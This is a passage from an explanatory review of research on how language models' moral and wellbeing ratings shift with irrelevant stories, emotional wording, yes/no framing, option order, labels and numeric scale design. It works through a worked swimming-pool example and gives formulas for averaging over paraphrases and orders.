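A prompt may also contain text unrelated to the action. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short stories before moral scenarios. The stories described pleasant, neutral or unpleasant experiences, such as a picnic or a foul smell. In scenarios with a clearly better action, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose that action by over 30 percent on average. Shaw and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options and read the probabilities directly, so sampling noise can't explain the drop.

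Most of Llama's decline seems to come from the extra text itself rather than its unpleasantness. Every kind of story lowered its score, even the pleasant ones, and the largest drop for any model compared with a neutral story was only a little over 10 percent. Models also judged other people more harshly. Unpleasant stories raised the probability that Qwen3 4B would call an everyday action wrong by more than 20 percent compared with no story, and by more than 15 percent compared with a neutral story. For GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, most effects on judgments of others were too small to distinguish from chance.

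Emotional words inside the description had a similar effect. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), Saim and Jiang added a feeling to 4,678 contested everyday situations, as in "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy", and seven models rated how acceptable each version was from 1 to 7. Qwen3 8B's ratings changed most, rising by an average of 1.21 points with positive feelings and falling by 1.15 with negative ones. GPT-5.1's ratings rose by only 0.12 and fell by only 0.24. The larger shifts can't plausibly be chance, because they are averages over so many situations. A shift of 1.2 points on this scale corresponds to 4 points on a scale from -10 to +10.

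Saim and Jiang also compared the average ratings of reasonable and unreasonable claims within groups of four nearly identical claims, two of each kind. Adding the same feeling to all four claims reversed the order of these averages in up to 20 percent of groups for Llama 3.1 8B, but in 3 to 4 percent for GPT-5.1. Their main results don't include how often the order reverses when the same claims are rated again unchanged, so some of these reversals may be random. Four people also rated 100 of the situations. Adding positive feelings shifted their ratings by +0.20 and adding negative ones shifted them by +0.25, but they differed too much from one another for a sample of four to show how people in general respond.

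Remorse raised the models' acceptability ratings even though it is an unpleasant feeling. That may be right for a moral judgment, because remorse suggests that someone recognises a wrong, but wellbeing ratings need a different standard. If a parent feels relief at cutting a teenage daughter off from the internet, the parent's rating should rise because the relief is part of the parent's wellbeing. The daughter's rating should not change unless the relief is evidence about her situation.

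Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started with 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang's leader to save hostages. They then changed details that many people consider morally relevant, by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with the decision-maker's family. Across 22 models, most of these changes made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking option.

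A survey of 132 people found shifts of a similar size, so the models' shifts are not simply errors, though people responded most to family ties and most of the models to stated benefits. If the decision-maker is a relative of the hostage, the hostage's wellbeing rating should stay the same, because the hostage loses as much by dying, but the total should also include the relative's grief. The effect of describing suffering vividly is harder to judge, because "terrified screams" may only emphasise what the reader already knew or may describe more fear than the original wording did.

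### The pull of "yes", "no" and doing nothing

The form of the question can matter even when the description stays fixed. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with people on realistic dilemmas. In the first study, which used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans, the models usually endorsed inaction over action. People show this omission bias too, but it was stronger in the models. The bias matters for wellbeing because a utilitarian sum counts a loss equally whether someone's action or inaction caused it. It is an open question whether the bias carries over from moral advice to separate ratings of each person's wellbeing.

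Cheung and colleagues report that a second study, with 490 people, repeated the result and also found a bias towards answering "no" in moral dilemmas. Every model except GPT-4o tended to do this, unlike the human participants. The technology news site 404 Media gave the example of a roommate who needs help while you are on an important call. A model may answer "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call and when asked whether you should stay on it.

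A "no" of this kind has several possible causes, and the usual check, which asks the question both ways round, can't separate them. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, distinguishes four influences on the answer:

- the model's stance, meaning its underlying view of the action;
- the position of the option on the page;
- the word "yes" or "no" itself;
- the verdict, meaning a preference for affirming or rejecting whatever the question proposes.

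The method compares pairs of questions that differ in one respect. Let *p*₊ be the probability that the model endorses the action when "yes" is the endorsing answer ("Do you approve?"), and *p*₋ the probability that it does so when "no" is ("Do you oppose?"). Then

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

where *z* measures the stance and *b* the pull of the answer. If a model says "yes" to the first question 40 percent of the time and "no" to the second 90 percent of the time, *z* is 0.3 and *b* is -0.5. The model mildly favours the action, but it has a strong pull towards "no".

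The position and labels of the answer options can distort answers by themselves. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed moral judgments. Printing "yes" first in half of the prompts and "no" first in the other half separates the effect of position from other effects. Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B and varied which letter meant which answer, so any remaining preference for affirming the question can't come from the word "yes".

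Huang ran these tests on ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, with 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest total pull, -0.91 on a scale from -1 to 1. A preference for the word "no" accounted for 0.70 of it, and a preference for the option printed last for 0.21. GPT-5.6 Luna's total was only -0.08, but with neutral labels it had a pull of +0.42 towards affirming the question. In an ordinary yes/no question, a pull towards affirming can cancel a pull towards the word "no", so a model with both may pass the usual check.

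Reasoning helped more here than it did with the Reddit posts, though unevenly. It moved Sonnet 4.5's total pull 0.70 closer to zero. At GPT-5.6 Luna's highest tested reasoning setting, the pull towards affirming halved to +0.22, but the total pull hardly changed. At the low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered without any reasoning in 96.5 percent of calls.

Numerical answers were much steadier than yes/no answers, which is the most useful result for wellbeing ratings. Huang had the models rate how acceptable each option was under 24 combinations of wording, scale and direction. The typical spread between equivalent versions was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the model and its settings, with a median of 0.14, again on a scale from -1 to 1. This supports asking for a number, but the median spread would still be 1.4 points on a scale from -10 to +10, enough to reverse the decision about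 the swimming pool.

### Averaging over paraphrases

The usual remedy is to ask in many different wordings and average the results. Suppose that wordings shift a rating by amounts with standard deviation τ, that identical runs vary with standard deviation σ, and that all the wordings share an error *b*. With *J* independently chosen wordings and *k* runs of each, the expected squared error is

$$E = b^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Jk}$$

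If τ is 1.4, as Huang's median would suggest, σ is 1 and there is no shared error, the typical error is 1.4 points after 25 runs of one wording but 0.3 points after one run each of 25 wordings, which takes the same number of calls. It is therefore better to vary the wording between repeated runs.

Adding more paraphrases does not remove an error that they all share. A model that tends to say yes will lean towards yes on "Do you approve?", "Do you support this?" and "Are you in favour?". Adding "Do you oppose this?" removes most of that bias, because a yes now counts against the action. Likewise, a wellbeing prompt that asks how much an action helps someone should have a counterpart that asks how much it harms them.

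Only other descriptions of the same facts can balance a slanted description; varying the rest of the prompt does not. Sauter and Schirmer averaged 60 answers for each dilemma, from three forms of the question, two orders of the options and ten repeats. The shifts of 5 to 15 points remained because they came from the description, which was the same in all 60 prompts.

Someone then has to decide which descriptions state the same facts. Language models can write paraphrases quickly, but a person should check them, because the Reddit rewrites contained unintended changes. If a paraphrase leaves out a fact, the average includes a rating of a different action.

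Choosing the mix of paraphrases also takes judgment. In the drug example, equal numbers of the two descriptions give the drug an average of 5.5, so it rates above the operation at 5. With three descriptions of deaths for every one of lives saved, the drug's average is 4.75 and the operation rates higher. Even an equal mix depends on which descriptions are included, because "70 patients survive" is also accurate and adding it would tilt the mix towards good news. There is no complete list of fair descriptions to sample from at random. Whoever runs the ratings can at least fix the list before seeing any scores and publish the result for each wording, so that others can check whether the highest-rated action depends on the mix.

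## Sensitivity to the order in which options are presented

Averaging over paraphrases doesn't remove order bias if every paraphrase lists the same option first. Suppose the council clerk asks a model which action is better for Amina and Daniel, and always lists "close the pool" above "patch the leaks". A model strongly biased towards the first option will favour closing the pool in every wording and on every run.

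### Three order effects and how to test for them

The best-known effect comes from which option appears first in a pairwise comparison. The swap test runs each comparison in both orders and counts how often the verdict changes. Norman and colleagues used this test and found that Qwen3 8B's verdict changed 19 percent of the time.

Items that the model rated earlier in the same prompt can also affect its later ratings, including in direct scoring. When a model scores Daniel, the "-4" it gave Amina is already in the text it is continuing, and might pull Daniel's score down or make his gain look larger by contrast. Researchers can test for this by putting the same item at different places in the list and comparing its scores with the one it gets alone. With seven items, seven rotations put every item in every place once, without running all 5,040 possible orders. Each item still follows the same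 neighbour in nearly every rotation, so it helps to add a few random orders.

There is only indirect evidence on whether earlier ratings in a prompt influence later ones. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), models judged pairs of job applicants' cover letters, either by comparing the two or by rating each separately. Ratings were further from neutral when the models compared the letters, so seeing another item can affect a rating. In *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed when long logs of software repairs were placed before the questions, but those logs contained no earlier ratings that could have influenced the next one. Until someone tests this directly, it is safest to have the model rate one action's effect on one person in each prompt.

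The labels on the options, such as "Case 1" or "(A)", can also attract a model. An ordinary swap test can't separate this from position, because each description moves to a new place and gets a new label at the same time. Swapping only the labels helps to tell them apart:

| Change to the prompt | If the model follows position | If the model follows the label | If the model follows the content |
|---|---|---|---|
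| Labels trade places, descriptions stay | Same action chosen | Other action chosen | Same action chosen |
| Descriptions trade places, labels stay | Other action chosen | Other action chosen | Same action chosen |

### How labels distorted a study of moral dilemmas

Oh and Demberg ran both tests while rechecking a study by Takemoto. The dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the respondent chooses who dies. Takemoto had concluded that most of the models tested shared people's preference for saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

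Oh and Demberg first reproduced the published result for Llama 2 7B. When they replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and its apparent values almost completely reversed. A model that always chooses (B) should show no values in a balanced test, but in this data the option that saved more people was "Case 1" three times as often as it was "Case 2". A habit of choosing the first option therefore looked like a preference for saving more people, and a habit of choosing the second looked like a preference for saving fewer.

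With balanced data, some models showed almost no preference on many dimensions. Larger models still showed several preferences, though often different ones from those in the earlier study. Oh and Demberg then varied the prompts for four open models. Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent of the four, changed its choice in 19 percent of dilemmas when the descriptions were swapped and in 37 percent when only the labels were swapped. It gave the same answer under all 16 versions of the prompt in only 13 percent of dilemmas. Some of this is sampling noise, since the temperature was 0.6, and the study didn't rerun identical prompts to measure how much. The mildest formatting change altered 11 percent of answers, so the noise can't be much larger than that.

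The label swap also has a flaw, because few texts list option B before option A. On easy questions, where one option killed people and the other spared them, Llama 3.1 70B was right 98 percent of the time with (A) and (B) in the usual order but only 79 percent of the time with the letters reversed. Its 37 percent may therefore partly reflect an unfamiliar layout. Mistral 7B had the opposite pattern, changing 10 percent of its choices when the labels moved and 78 percent when the descriptions did. Oh and Demberg attribute this to a preferred label, but a preferred position fits better, because a model that followed the label would have changed its choice in both tests.

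The effect of order also depended on the kind of dilemma. Oh and Demberg selected dilemmas whose options differed in one respect. They counted an answer as changed unless the model made the same choice in the original prompt and both swapped versions, one with each set of labels. For Llama 3.1 70B, swapping the descriptions changed 4 percent of choices between humans and pets, 16 percent between larger and smaller groups, and 76 percent between men and women.

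Oh and Demberg conclude that the earlier findings can't be upheld, and their evidence is strong for the smaller models. They also conclude that the models can't reason about moral dilemmas, which is harder to defend because someone who thinks a man's life and a woman's life are equally valuable has no reason to give the same answer each time. The four models also date from 2023 and 2024.

### Why a cycle rules out any set of scores

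Swap tests check one pair at a time. Another test checks whether a model's judgments across several pairs are transitive, meaning that if it judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it also judges A worse than C. If it instead judges C worse than A, the three judgments form a cycle.

No set of scores can represent a cycle. If *h* is a score for harm, the three verdicts require

$$h(A) > h(B) > h(C) > h(A)$$

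and no number is larger than itself. A utilitarian who relied on such verdicts could not say which action is best, because every action is worse than some other.

Direct scoring can't reveal sensitivity to the order of options. Any set of scores, such as -4, -2 and 3, can be ranked, so a table of wellbeing ratings looks coherent even if the model's pairwise choices would contradict it.

Transitivity is also a modest requirement, because a model could pass every test of it without producing scores that can be meaningfully added. The scores 1, 2 and 3 give the same ranking as 1, 2 and 100, but very different totals in a utilitarian sum.

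### A test with 60 sets of choices

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) looked for cycles in the moral judgments of five models. It used one-sentence descriptions of seven kinds of wrong: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, and violations of liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The descriptions were divided into six blocks, from most to least severe, with one wrong of each kind in each block. In the fourth block, for example, a woman swerves to run over a squirrel, and a coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for a rival team.

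Wasson and colleagues gave each model six blocks of comparisons, each covering all 21 possible pairs of seven wrongs. For each pair, they asked the model which situation was morally worse and told it to answer only "1" or "2". They then repeated every comparison with the two situations swapped, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model, or 60 sets in all. They read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly, so randomness from sampling answers can't explain the results.

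They applied three tests to each set:

- The weak test asks whether one ranking agrees with all 21 choices, counting any probability of at least 50 percent as agreement.
- The decisive test raises that threshold to 90 percent.
- The mixture test asks whether the probabilities could come from drawing a ranking at random from a fixed collection each time.

| Model | Sets passing the weak test (of 12) | Decisive test (of 12) | Mixture test (of 12) | Blocks with the same result in both orders (of 6) |
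|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 |

Thirty-six of the 60 sets were transitive, whereas choosing at random within each pair would produce a transitive set about once in 416 tries. Most of the failures were small. The cycles that Wasson and colleagues list involve 39 of the 2,100 possible groups of three wrongs, or 1.9 percent, whereas random choices would make a quarter of the groups cyclic.

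The effect of order is more worrying. Swapping the order of the situations changed the ranking or the list of cycles in 26 of 30 cases, and in eight it changed whether the set passed the weak test. Of the four stable cases, two repeated the same cycle, and the other two were blocks on which GPT-5.2 gave the same complete ranking in both orders.

The figure of 26 counts small and large changes alike. On the first block, the swap only exchanged two neighbouring wrongs in GPT-5.2's ranking. On the fifth, it reversed 20 of Llama 4's 21 verdicts, so in those 20 pairs the model chose the same position both times. Yet Llama 4's verdicts passed the weak test both before and after the swap. If the options always appear in a fixed order, a model that always picks the first one will produce a perfectly transitive ranking that matches the order of the list. A transitive ranking is therefore weak evidence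 of judgment unless it stays much the same after a swap.

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets. With these averages, four of the five models passed both the weak test and the mixture test. Their rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm first and disloyalty last, much as people tend to rank them. Gemini passed the mixture test after averaging, although none of its 12 sets had passed it on its own.

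Even a model that always picks situation 1 passes both tests after averaging over the two orders. Its average is 50 percent for every pair, which passes the weak test as a seven-way tie and the mixture test as an equal mix of every possible ranking.

Wasson and colleagues call the tidy averaged ranking an artifact and report that it matches none of the separate sets. Their detailed results confirm the mismatch for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but show GPT-5.2 giving its averaged ranking in both orders of the fourth block. Even a complete mismatch wouldn't prove the average wrong, since the mean of 25 noisy ratings may equal none of them. Averaging may have recovered a real tendency to treat physical harm as worse than disloyalty, as the human raters did in every block, but it can't show that the model's separate judgments were stable.

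The study has several limits as evidence about wellbeing ratings. It measured moral wrongness, and some of the wrongs, such as eating pizza off a corpse in a morgue, may hurt nobody. Each block grouped wrongs of similar severity, so many of the choices were close. The models answered without reasoning, and the most probable first token doesn't always match the answer a model gives when it can write more. The study left out Claude because its provider doesn't release token probabilities.

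### The case for coherent preferences

Mazeika and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion with a similar method. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using pairs drawn from 500 outcomes that ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They generally asked each question ten times in each order and combined the answers into one probability per pair.

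They then fitted a utility to every outcome with a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve. If the curves of two outcomes have means *m*₁ and *m*₂ and variances *v*₁ and *v*₂, the gap between them, in standard deviations, is

$$d = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}}$$

The probability of preferring the first outcome is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *d*. If the first outcome's mean is one point higher and each variance is 0.5, *d* is 1, and the model should choose the first outcome 84 percent of the time. Fitting adjusts the means and variances until these predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible. If the fitted utilities also predict choices left out of the fitting, the preferences are coherent in this sense.

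The fit improved as models became larger, and the largest models' choices formed cycles in less than 1 percent of groups of three outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. The paper also found that promising a model an outcome it ranked highly didn't improve its work, but this matters little here because a rating can be accurate whether or not the model acts on it.

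These results conflict less with those of Wasson and colleagues than they appear to. One study counts groups of three and the other counts whole sets, and a set of seven contains 35 such groups. If each group had an independent 1 percent chance of being cyclic, about 30 percent of sets would contain at least one cycle. Mazeika and colleagues also combined the two orders before looking for cycles, and many of their comparisons were easy. Together, the studies suggest that recent models can rank very different outcomes consistently, but that their rankings of similar outcomes may depend on the order in which the options are presented.

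Mazeika and colleagues interpret order effects as expressions of indifference. GPT-4o chose \$10,000 over a car, and a car over \$1,000, regardless of the order in which the options were presented. When the sum was \$3,000, it answered "A" in both orders, choosing whichever option came first. On this interpretation, always answering "A" means that the model values the two options about equally, and averaging over both orders correctly gives a 50–50 preference.

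They add that averaging made the utilities predict new choices better for many models. But averaging would improve the predictions whether the model found the options equal or had failed to compare them, so this result doesn't show which happened. The car example is better evidence that the model found the options equal, because the position effect disappeared once one option was clearly better. The results for men and women in the Moral Machine dilemmas also fit this explanation. Llama 4's 20 reversals fit it less well, unless the model found almost all seven wrongs equally bad.

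Khan and colleagues criticised a different part of the method, its lack of a neutral answer. One of the best-known results in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives from pairs of the same 11 countries, presenting each pair in both orders. With four answer options and no midpoint, the model ranked lives in some countries above lives in others. When they added a fifth option, "no preference", the model chose it every time.

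The neutral answer might be the model's real judgment or a polite reply it learned in training, and this experiment on one model doesn't show which. But the experiment does show that a forced choice can make a slight leaning look like a firm hierarchy. The Thurstonian formula makes this worse, because the distance between two utilities depends on how consistently the model chooses, not on how much better one outcome is. If a model always preferred \$1,001 to \$1,000, the formula would put a wide gap between them. A good fit therefore supports a ranking but gives little support to exchange rates between lives, and even less to sums of wellbeing.

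In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' estimates of willingness to pay are consistent with each other. If a model estimates that someone would pay \$30 for one item and \$20 for another, it should also estimate that \$10 would make up for swapping the first for the second. Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function faithfully summarises the models' answers. They did not study wellbeing ratings, but a utilitarian sum needs the same kind of consistency between differences.

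### What averaging over both orders can hide

Averaging over both orders removes a pull towards one position if the pull is equally strong each time. Let *s* be the strength of the model's judgment that one action is better and *b* its pull towards the first position, both measured in log-odds, a scale on which zero means 50–50. The probabilities of choosing that action when it comes first and when it comes second are

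$$q_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s+b)}}, \qquad q_2 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-b)}}$$

Suppose that *s* is 1 and *b* is 3. The model chooses the action 98 percent of the time when it comes first and 12 percent of the time when it comes second. The average is 55 percent, which is correctly above 50 but well below the 73 percent the model would give without the pull toward the first option. Averaging the log-odds instead recovers the 73 percent exactly, but requires access to the probabilities or many samples.

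Averaging a model's answers over both orders can hide its sensitivity to order. A model that gives 50 percent in both orders has the same average as one that gives 100 percent in one order and zero in the other. Anyone who publishes averaged comparisons should therefore let the model answer "no difference" and also publish the flip rate, which is how often the model's choice changes when the order is reversed.

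If a model's choice between closing the pool and patching it depends on which comes first, the clerk should also follow up, as with the car, for example by raising the patch's chance of failure from 10 to 90 percent. Patching brings Daniel no work, so only Amina's -4 counts, and patching would score 0.9 × -4 = -3.6. Closing would still score -1. If the model now favours closing in both orders, the original choice was probably close, and treating it as a tie would do little harm. If its choice still depends on the order, the model has not compared the two actions, and their effects on wellbeing could differ greatly despite the average of 50 percent.

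## Sensitivity to the numeric scale

A utilitarian sum depends on the distances between scores as well as their order. Suppose a model rates the effects of action A on two people as 4 and 4, and the effects of action B on them as 7 and 0. A has the higher total, 8 to 7. If the model had given a 3 instead of each 4, the order of the effects would be the same, but B would have the higher total, 7 to 6.

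Some distortions do no harm. Suppose a scale turns each true score *w* into *aw* + *b*, where *a* is positive. The total for an action that affects *n* people becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (a w_i + b) = a\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i + nb$$

Multiplying every score by the same positive factor *a* never changes which action scores best. Adding the same amount *b* to every score makes no difference either, provided the model rates the same people under every action, including people the action doesn't affect. But no choice of *a* and *b* turns 0, 4 and 7 into 0, 3 and 7. An uneven distortion like this can change which action scores best even though the individual scores stay in the same order.

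### The parts of a scale

The swimming-pool prompt asked for a whole number from -10 to +10. This scale has 21 steps, and higher numbers are better. Zero is labelled "no change", and the two ends are described in words. Scales can differ in their range, number of steps, direction or labels, and any of these differences could affect a rating. For example, 0 to 4 and 3 to 7 both have five steps but use different numbers, and a scale on which 1 means excellent and 5 means terrible reverses the usual direction.

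To compare scores from different ranges, researchers convert them to a common scale, such as 0 to 100:

$$s' = 100 \times \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

On this scale, Amina's -4 becomes 30. If the range didn't affect the model's judgment, the converted score would be the same whichever range the prompt used.

### Which range matches people best

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and 12 graduate students score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items included moral scenarios, chatbot answers and summaries. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the study varied the range without restricting the number of steps. The table compares the models' average score for each item with the students' average. The intraclass correlation used here counts constant shifts as error.

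| Scale | All items: intraclass correlation | All items: average gap, as share of scale | Moral scenarios: intraclass correlation | Moral scenarios: average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% | 0.891 | 9.5% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% | 0.843 | 10.5% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% | 0.857 | 9.7% |

The 0–5 scale did best overall and the 0–10 scale worst, but the differences are small. For moral scenarios, the average gap would be about 2 points on a scale from -10 to +10, and switching from the worst scale to the best would reduce it by only 0.2 points. The best scale also varied by task, with 0–10 giving the highest correlation for chatbot answers and 0–100 for judgments of sentence similarity.

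The students may have caused part of the difference, because they also rated every item on all three scales. The six men agreed with one another less on 0–10 than on 0–5 (0.836 compared with 0.904), while agreement among the six women hardly changed. The men's agreement with the models also fell more than the women's (by 0.088 compared with 0.026). Li and colleagues reran two of the models at four temperatures, and the models agreed with the students more on 0–5 than on 0–10 every time. Sampling noise in the models is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the students could still have contributed to it, because their scores were the same in every comparison.

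Each model's scores also changed with the numeric scale. Across the three scales, the average intraclass correlation was 0.958 for moral scenarios but only 0.740 for chatbot answers. Some of this variation would occur even if the scale stayed the same, because the models ran at temperature one. The high correlation for moral scenarios is encouraging for wellbeing ratings, although it may be partly due to the scenarios differing more from one another than the chatbot answers do.

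### Negative numbers

A wellbeing scale must go below zero, but none of those three does. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 ranges, including -5 to 5. At temperature zero, GPT-5-mini used each range to score the same set of answers, which came from eight benchmarks covering maths, science, coding, instruction-following, writing and open-ended requests.

The main tables give the average converted score (out of 100) on each range and the share of answers whose converted score differs by more than 10 points from the one on the 0–5 scale. Both figures measure change relative to the 0–5 scale, not agreement with people, so they can't show whether -5 to 5 is a better or worse scale.

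On the -5 to 5 scale, the average stayed within 2 points of the 0–5 average on every benchmark, but it differed more from the 0–10 average on some of them. The -5 to 5 and 0–10 scales have the same width and number of whole-number steps, but -5 to 5 puts zero in the middle. Its average was 4.3, 5.0 and 6.9 points higher than the 0–10 average on the three benchmarks of writing and open-ended requests. On the other five, the difference was between -1.9 and +1.3 points.

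Each of the three larger shifts is an average over at least 256 answers, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. A more plausible explanation is that models take a negative number to mean "bad" and a low positive number to mean only "not very good". An answer worth 4 out of 10 should get -1 on the scale with negative numbers, but a model may seldom give a negative score to a passable answer. On a wellbeing scale, a negative score is supposed to mean something bad, since -1 means that someone is worse off. But if models also avoid negative scores for mild harms, the total will be too high. Shifts of the same relative size would add 0.9 to 1.4 points per person on a scale from -10 to +10.

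The figures for individual answers are harder to interpret because ordinary variation between repeat runs could explain much of the difference between scales. Averaged over the eight benchmarks, 13 percent of scores on the -5 to 5 scale differed by more than 10 points from the score on the 0–5 scale, compared with 10 percent on the 0–10 scale. In a second study by largely the same team, GPT-5-mini gave a different score on about 20 percent of identical reruns when it graded summaries on a five-point scale, where one step is 25 points out of 100.

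The range can also change scores without changing a ranking. The team compared the average scores that eight models' answers received on six ranges. On open-ended requests, a range from 0.74 to 1.48 lowered the averages by 9.8 points compared with 0–5, but the models stayed in the same order.

### Favoured numbers

A favoured number is one that a model gives far more often than the items justify, such as 7.0 for GPT-5-mini. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave the top score to 79 percent of answers. On a deliberately awkward range, from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which it gave to 58.5 percent of answers. Although 7.0 looks like a top mark, it converts to only 80 out of 100 on that range. When the range ran from 6.0 to 7.0, the most common score was again 7.0, which then converted to 100.

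Favoured numbers can distort ordinary wellbeing scales as well as unusual ranges like 6.2 to 7.2. If a model tends to give 4 for any moderate benefit, it will give the same score to benefits that deserve 3 and 5. Raising a 3 to a 4 is the same change that reversed the choice between A and B.

Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, traced models' tendency to favour certain numbers to alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. They had four small open models rate translations and grammar corrections from 0 to 9, before and after this training. Scores varied widely before the training but clustered around 8 for most languages afterwards, even though the spread of human ratings differed between languages.

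The team measured this clustering with kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and long tails. For English-to-German translations, the kurtosis of Llama 3 8B's scores rose from 2.5 to 21, compared with 1.5 for the human scores.

Alignment training still made the models better raters in most cases. For translations from Romanian to English, for example, the correlation between Llama's scores and human scores rose from 0.57 to 0.77. Sato and colleagues suggest that scores from the models without alignment training may have varied because those models followed the instructions poorly and answered partly at random, so a wide spread of scores is not proof of good judgment. The study used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may favour different numbers or have weaker biases.

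### Reversing the direction

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow the description of each point on a scale or favour particular numbers. Seven models scored texts on a scale with a verbal description for each point. The researchers then reversed the numbers, so that 1, rather than 5, meant excellent. A score of *s* on the reversed scale equals 6 - *s* on the original, so a model that follows the descriptions should give the same score in both directions after conversion.

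The team also ran the original prompt twice at temperature zero to separate the effect of direction from ordinary variation between runs. The table shows four models' results for 1,600 summaries or a sample of them.

| Model | Same score on an identical rerun | Same converted score after reversal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 81% | 17 points |
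| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 76% | 4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 points |

Reversing the scale affected Gemma much more than GPT-5.4. The two were about equally consistent after reversal, but Gemma almost always repeats its scores when the prompt stays the same, and GPT-5.4 does so less often. Across all the models and five benchmarks, scores agreed less after reversal than after rerunning the same prompt in 34 of 35 combinations. In 25 of those, the drop in agreement exceeded two percentage points and was too large to be plausibly due to chance.

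For six of the seven models, the direction of the scale mattered least when they checked a summary's facts against the original article, and most when they judged the summary's coherence or relevance. Rating wellbeing is more like judging coherence or relevance, because a model usually has no text in which it can check how much Amina will miss swimming.

The proposed fix is to average the scores from both directions. This improved the correlation with human ratings for 13 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark compared with a single run, though by no more than 0.04. Part of the improvement may come from finer scores. The average of 3 and 4 is 3.5, so averaging can separate two texts that would otherwise tie.

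If a model always gives the same number, averaging its scores from both directions of the scale always produces the midpoint. For example, a model that always answers 4 on a five-point scale gets a converted score of 2 when the scale is reversed, so its average is always 3. This average no longer depends on the direction of the scale, but it contains no information about the text. On a wellbeing scale centred on 0, a fixed answer of -4 would average to 0 for everyone, which would look like a finding that the action has no effect.

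Reversing a signed scale would also make +10 mean extreme harm, so a model's mistake might come from misreading the unusual sign rather than from a tendency to pick certain numbers. A safer test would use a scale from 0 to 20, with 10 marked as no change, and run it once with high numbers meaning benefit and once with high numbers meaning harm.

### Crowding towards the middle

Models may also avoid the ends of a scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 597 clock drawings from a screening test for cognitive impairment. The scale runs from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (an accurate clock), and the prompt described all six points. The sample contained about 100 drawings at each point. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet all gave too few scores of 0 and 5, and too many intermediate scores, especially 1 and 4.

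The overall statistics did not show this pattern. GPT-5's scores differed from the human scores by an average of only 0.67 points, and 92 percent were within one point. But the lowest scores matter most in a screening test, because they may indicate impairment.

Some crowding is unavoidable on any scale with limits, because a drawing that deserves a 5 can be scored too low but not too high. But the limits probably don't explain all the crowding, since an image-recognition program trained on human-scored drawings was about as accurate, with 91 percent of its scores within one point, and its scores closely followed the human distribution. Showing GPT-5 five scored examples for each point, 30 in all, didn't remove the crowding, and neither did taking the clinical terms out of the prompt.

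When a model's ratings crowd together, a utilitarian calculation can underweight severe harm to a few people. Suppose one action lowers one person's wellbeing by 10 points, and another lowers three people's wellbeing by 3 points each. The totals are -10 and -9, so the second action is better. If the model rates the severe harm -8 and the mild harms correctly, the totals become -8 and -9, and the first action wrongly appears better.

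### How well the repairs work

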